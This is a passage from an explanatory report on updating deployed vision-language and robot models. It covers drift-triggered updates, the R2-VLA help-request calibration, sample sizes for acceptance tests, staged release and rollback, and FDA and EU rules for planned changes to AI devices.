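On four sets of simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 77.9% to 88.7%. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 147 of 150 attempts, compared with 127 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The difference was larger with new backgrounds and unfamiliar objects, where it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and ordinary fine-tuning in 16. These results support the training method, but no experiment compared the trigger with a calendar schedule or a different threshold. People had to label the real robot's outcomes by hand.

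The same rule would be expensive in the stockroom. Twenty verdicts a day fill two windows of ten, so an assistant performing normally at 90% would cause about seven false alarms in 50 days, each starting a $500 update. A window of 100 verdicts takes five days to fill, but it gives a false alarm less than once in a thousand windows and almost always detects a fall to 60%.

A larger problem is that users' reactions are biased, so the share of positive verdicts is not a reliable measure of the assistant's accuracy. Checking a small random sample by hand each week would be fairer.

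Dasari suggests studying schedules that allow extra updates when drift appears. The stockroom staff could plan an update every 50 days, bring it forward if the hand-checked sample shows a clear fall in performance, and postpone it if the log holds too few usable events. A minimum gap of two or three weeks between updates would keep a run of false alarms from triggering several in quick succession.

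### Updating a memory in rounds

Keeping corrections in an external store avoids retraining, but changing the store still changes the system's behaviour. R2-VLA, the robot system in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore updates its store in rounds. The store stays fixed during a round while the system sets new expert corrections aside. When the round ends, for example after a certain number of tasks, the system adds the corrections and recalibrates the level of uncertainty above which it asks for help.

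To recalibrate, it runs a fresh set of $N$ tasks at each candidate level and counts the failures, $F$. If the user tolerates a failure rate of $\epsilon$, it calculates

$$p = P(B \le F), \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \epsilon)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of seeing this few failures or fewer if the true rate were exactly $\epsilon$. A small $p$ is evidence that the true rate is below $\epsilon$. With 100 tasks, a tolerated rate of 20% and 12 failures, $p$ is 2.5%, which would pass a 5% limit. If the system tries ten candidate levels, each has to pass a limit of 0.5%, so at most nine failures are acceptable. Among the levels that pass, the system picks the one at which it asks for help least often.

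In simulated tasks with three robot models, R2-VLA raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a version that used the store but got no help from an expert. It met the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. The expert, a separately trained model, took over in 21% to 49% of steps, so some of the gain is the expert's work. For one of the robot models, success was 62.8% without help, 65.5% with help requested at random moments, and 72.0% with equally frequent requests at moments R2-VLA chose. The choice of moments therefore accounts for most of that model's gain. Over later rounds, success rose further and requests for help became less frequent.

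Recalibration matters just as much after fine-tuning. Suppose the stockroom assistant answers "can't tell" whenever its confidence is below 0.8. Answers at 0.8 confidence might be right 80% of the time before an update but only 65% afterwards, so the staff should reset the limit with each new version. This takes less work than it does for a robot, because the staff can evaluate every candidate limit using a single answer to each test photograph and the confidence of that answer.

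In *Retrieve-then-Steer* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a robot adds each successful run to its memory immediately, instead of waiting for an update round, and uses similar past movements to guide new ones. On ten long simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 81.6% to 84.4% for one robot model and from 92.4% to 94.4% for a stronger one. A separate model classifies which runs succeeded, and a run approved by mistake can affect the next attempt, whereas updating in rounds leaves time to catch the error.

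### How large the acceptance test has to be

Whatever starts an update, the new version still has to pass its acceptance test. Suppose the current version gets 80% of questions right and the staff want to detect a fall to 78%. If each version answers a separate random sample, the number of cases per version is

$$m = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, $z_1$ is 1.96 and $z_2$ is 0.84, which gives about 6,500 cases for each version. The stockroom takes 65 days to receive that many questions for both.

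Giving both versions the same cases reduces the number a great deal, because cases that both get right or both get wrong reveal no difference. If $q$ is the share of cases that exactly one version gets right, the requirement becomes approximately

$$m \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,q}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

About 2,000 cases are enough when $q$ is 10%, and about 800 when $q$ is 4%. Labelling 2,000 photographs at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours. Most of that work is needed only once, as long as the staff correct the labels when a carton's contents change.

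How the staff interpret the result matters as much as the size of the test. If they accept any version that shows no statistically significant fall in accuracy, they will accept almost every version after a small test. It is safer to require evidence that any loss is small enough to tolerate. Suppose both versions are tested on the same 300 cases, and only the new version is right in 18 and only the old one in 12. The new version is ahead by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to +5.6. It would pass if the staff tolerate a loss of up to 2 points, but not if they tolerate only 1.

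Every protected skill needs its own test cases, and few companies can build thousands for each. For a secondary skill, about 120 shared cases are enough to detect a 10-point drop when $q$ is 15%. Staff should also compare each new version with the best earlier one, since seven updates that each lose just under 2 points could add up to a loss of almost 14 in a year.

### Staged release and rollback

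A version that passes the test can first run in the background, where it answers every question but workers see only the current version's answers. In ten days, the stockroom would collect 2,000 questions answered by both versions. The staff need to check only those where the two answers differ, because identical answers are either both right or both wrong. If the versions differ on 15% of questions, the staff would have 300 photographs to check, which would take two and a half hours.

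Background trials can't show how people respond to the new version, for instance whether they get annoyed when it asks for a second photograph. The next stage is therefore a canary, in which the new version answers only some of the questions. If workers ask 200 questions a day and the new version's error rate is 10 percentage points higher, giving it a fifth of the questions adds four mistakes a day, compared with 20 if it answered them all. Verdicts on a canary arrive slowly, so staff should also watch measures that don't depend on them, such as the length of answers and the share that ask for another photograph.

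If testing delays a release by $\ell$ days, the new version is already $\ell$ days out of date when it enters use, which adds $nvd\ell$ to the daily cost. For the stockroom, 15 days of trials add $6 to the original $20. The best interval stays the same as long as testing finishes before the next update is due. It finished too late in some of Dasari's simulations, where retraining and release took 520 steps but updates were scheduled every 500, so the system skipped every other update.

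The staff should set the conditions for a rollback before the release, when nobody yet has a stake in defending the new version. They have to compare the new version with the old version's accuracy today. If the old version was right 80% of the time after its own release but is right only 75% of the time now, a new version at 77% is disappointing but still better than going back. To measure the old version's current accuracy, the staff should keep it answering a sample of questions in the background for a few weeks.

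After a rollback, a performance trigger may fire again at once, before anybody has removed the bad events, because the restored version is as stale as before. The staff should pause the trigger until they have found the cause of the failure. Corrections collected while the failed version was in use can stay in the log once somebody has checked them, but approvals of its answers are less trustworthy and should stay out of the next batch.

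### Official rules on planned changes

In the United States, a company that changes an approved medical device may have to apply again. For devices that use AI, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned updates. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and release them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the changes it covers without a new application.

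The FDA issued this version of the guidance on August 18, 2025, as Yoo (2025) reports in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. An earlier version came out in December 2024. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Research covering 2023 to 2025 found that most makers of AI devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Other countries may adopt the idea, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for these plans, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

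The rules for models that write free text, as VLMs do, are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

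The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into a system's later inputs, which can happen whenever a system trains on its own answers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider needs to check which dates apply to its product.

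An assistant that only reads cartons would probably fall outside both sets of rules, but the staff could still write a one-page plan. The plan might allow new LoRA adapters trained on vetted events, rule out changes to the vision encoder, and specify the acceptance test, the release stages and the rollback conditions. Anything outside the plan, such as using the assistant to judge how fast people work, would need a new review.
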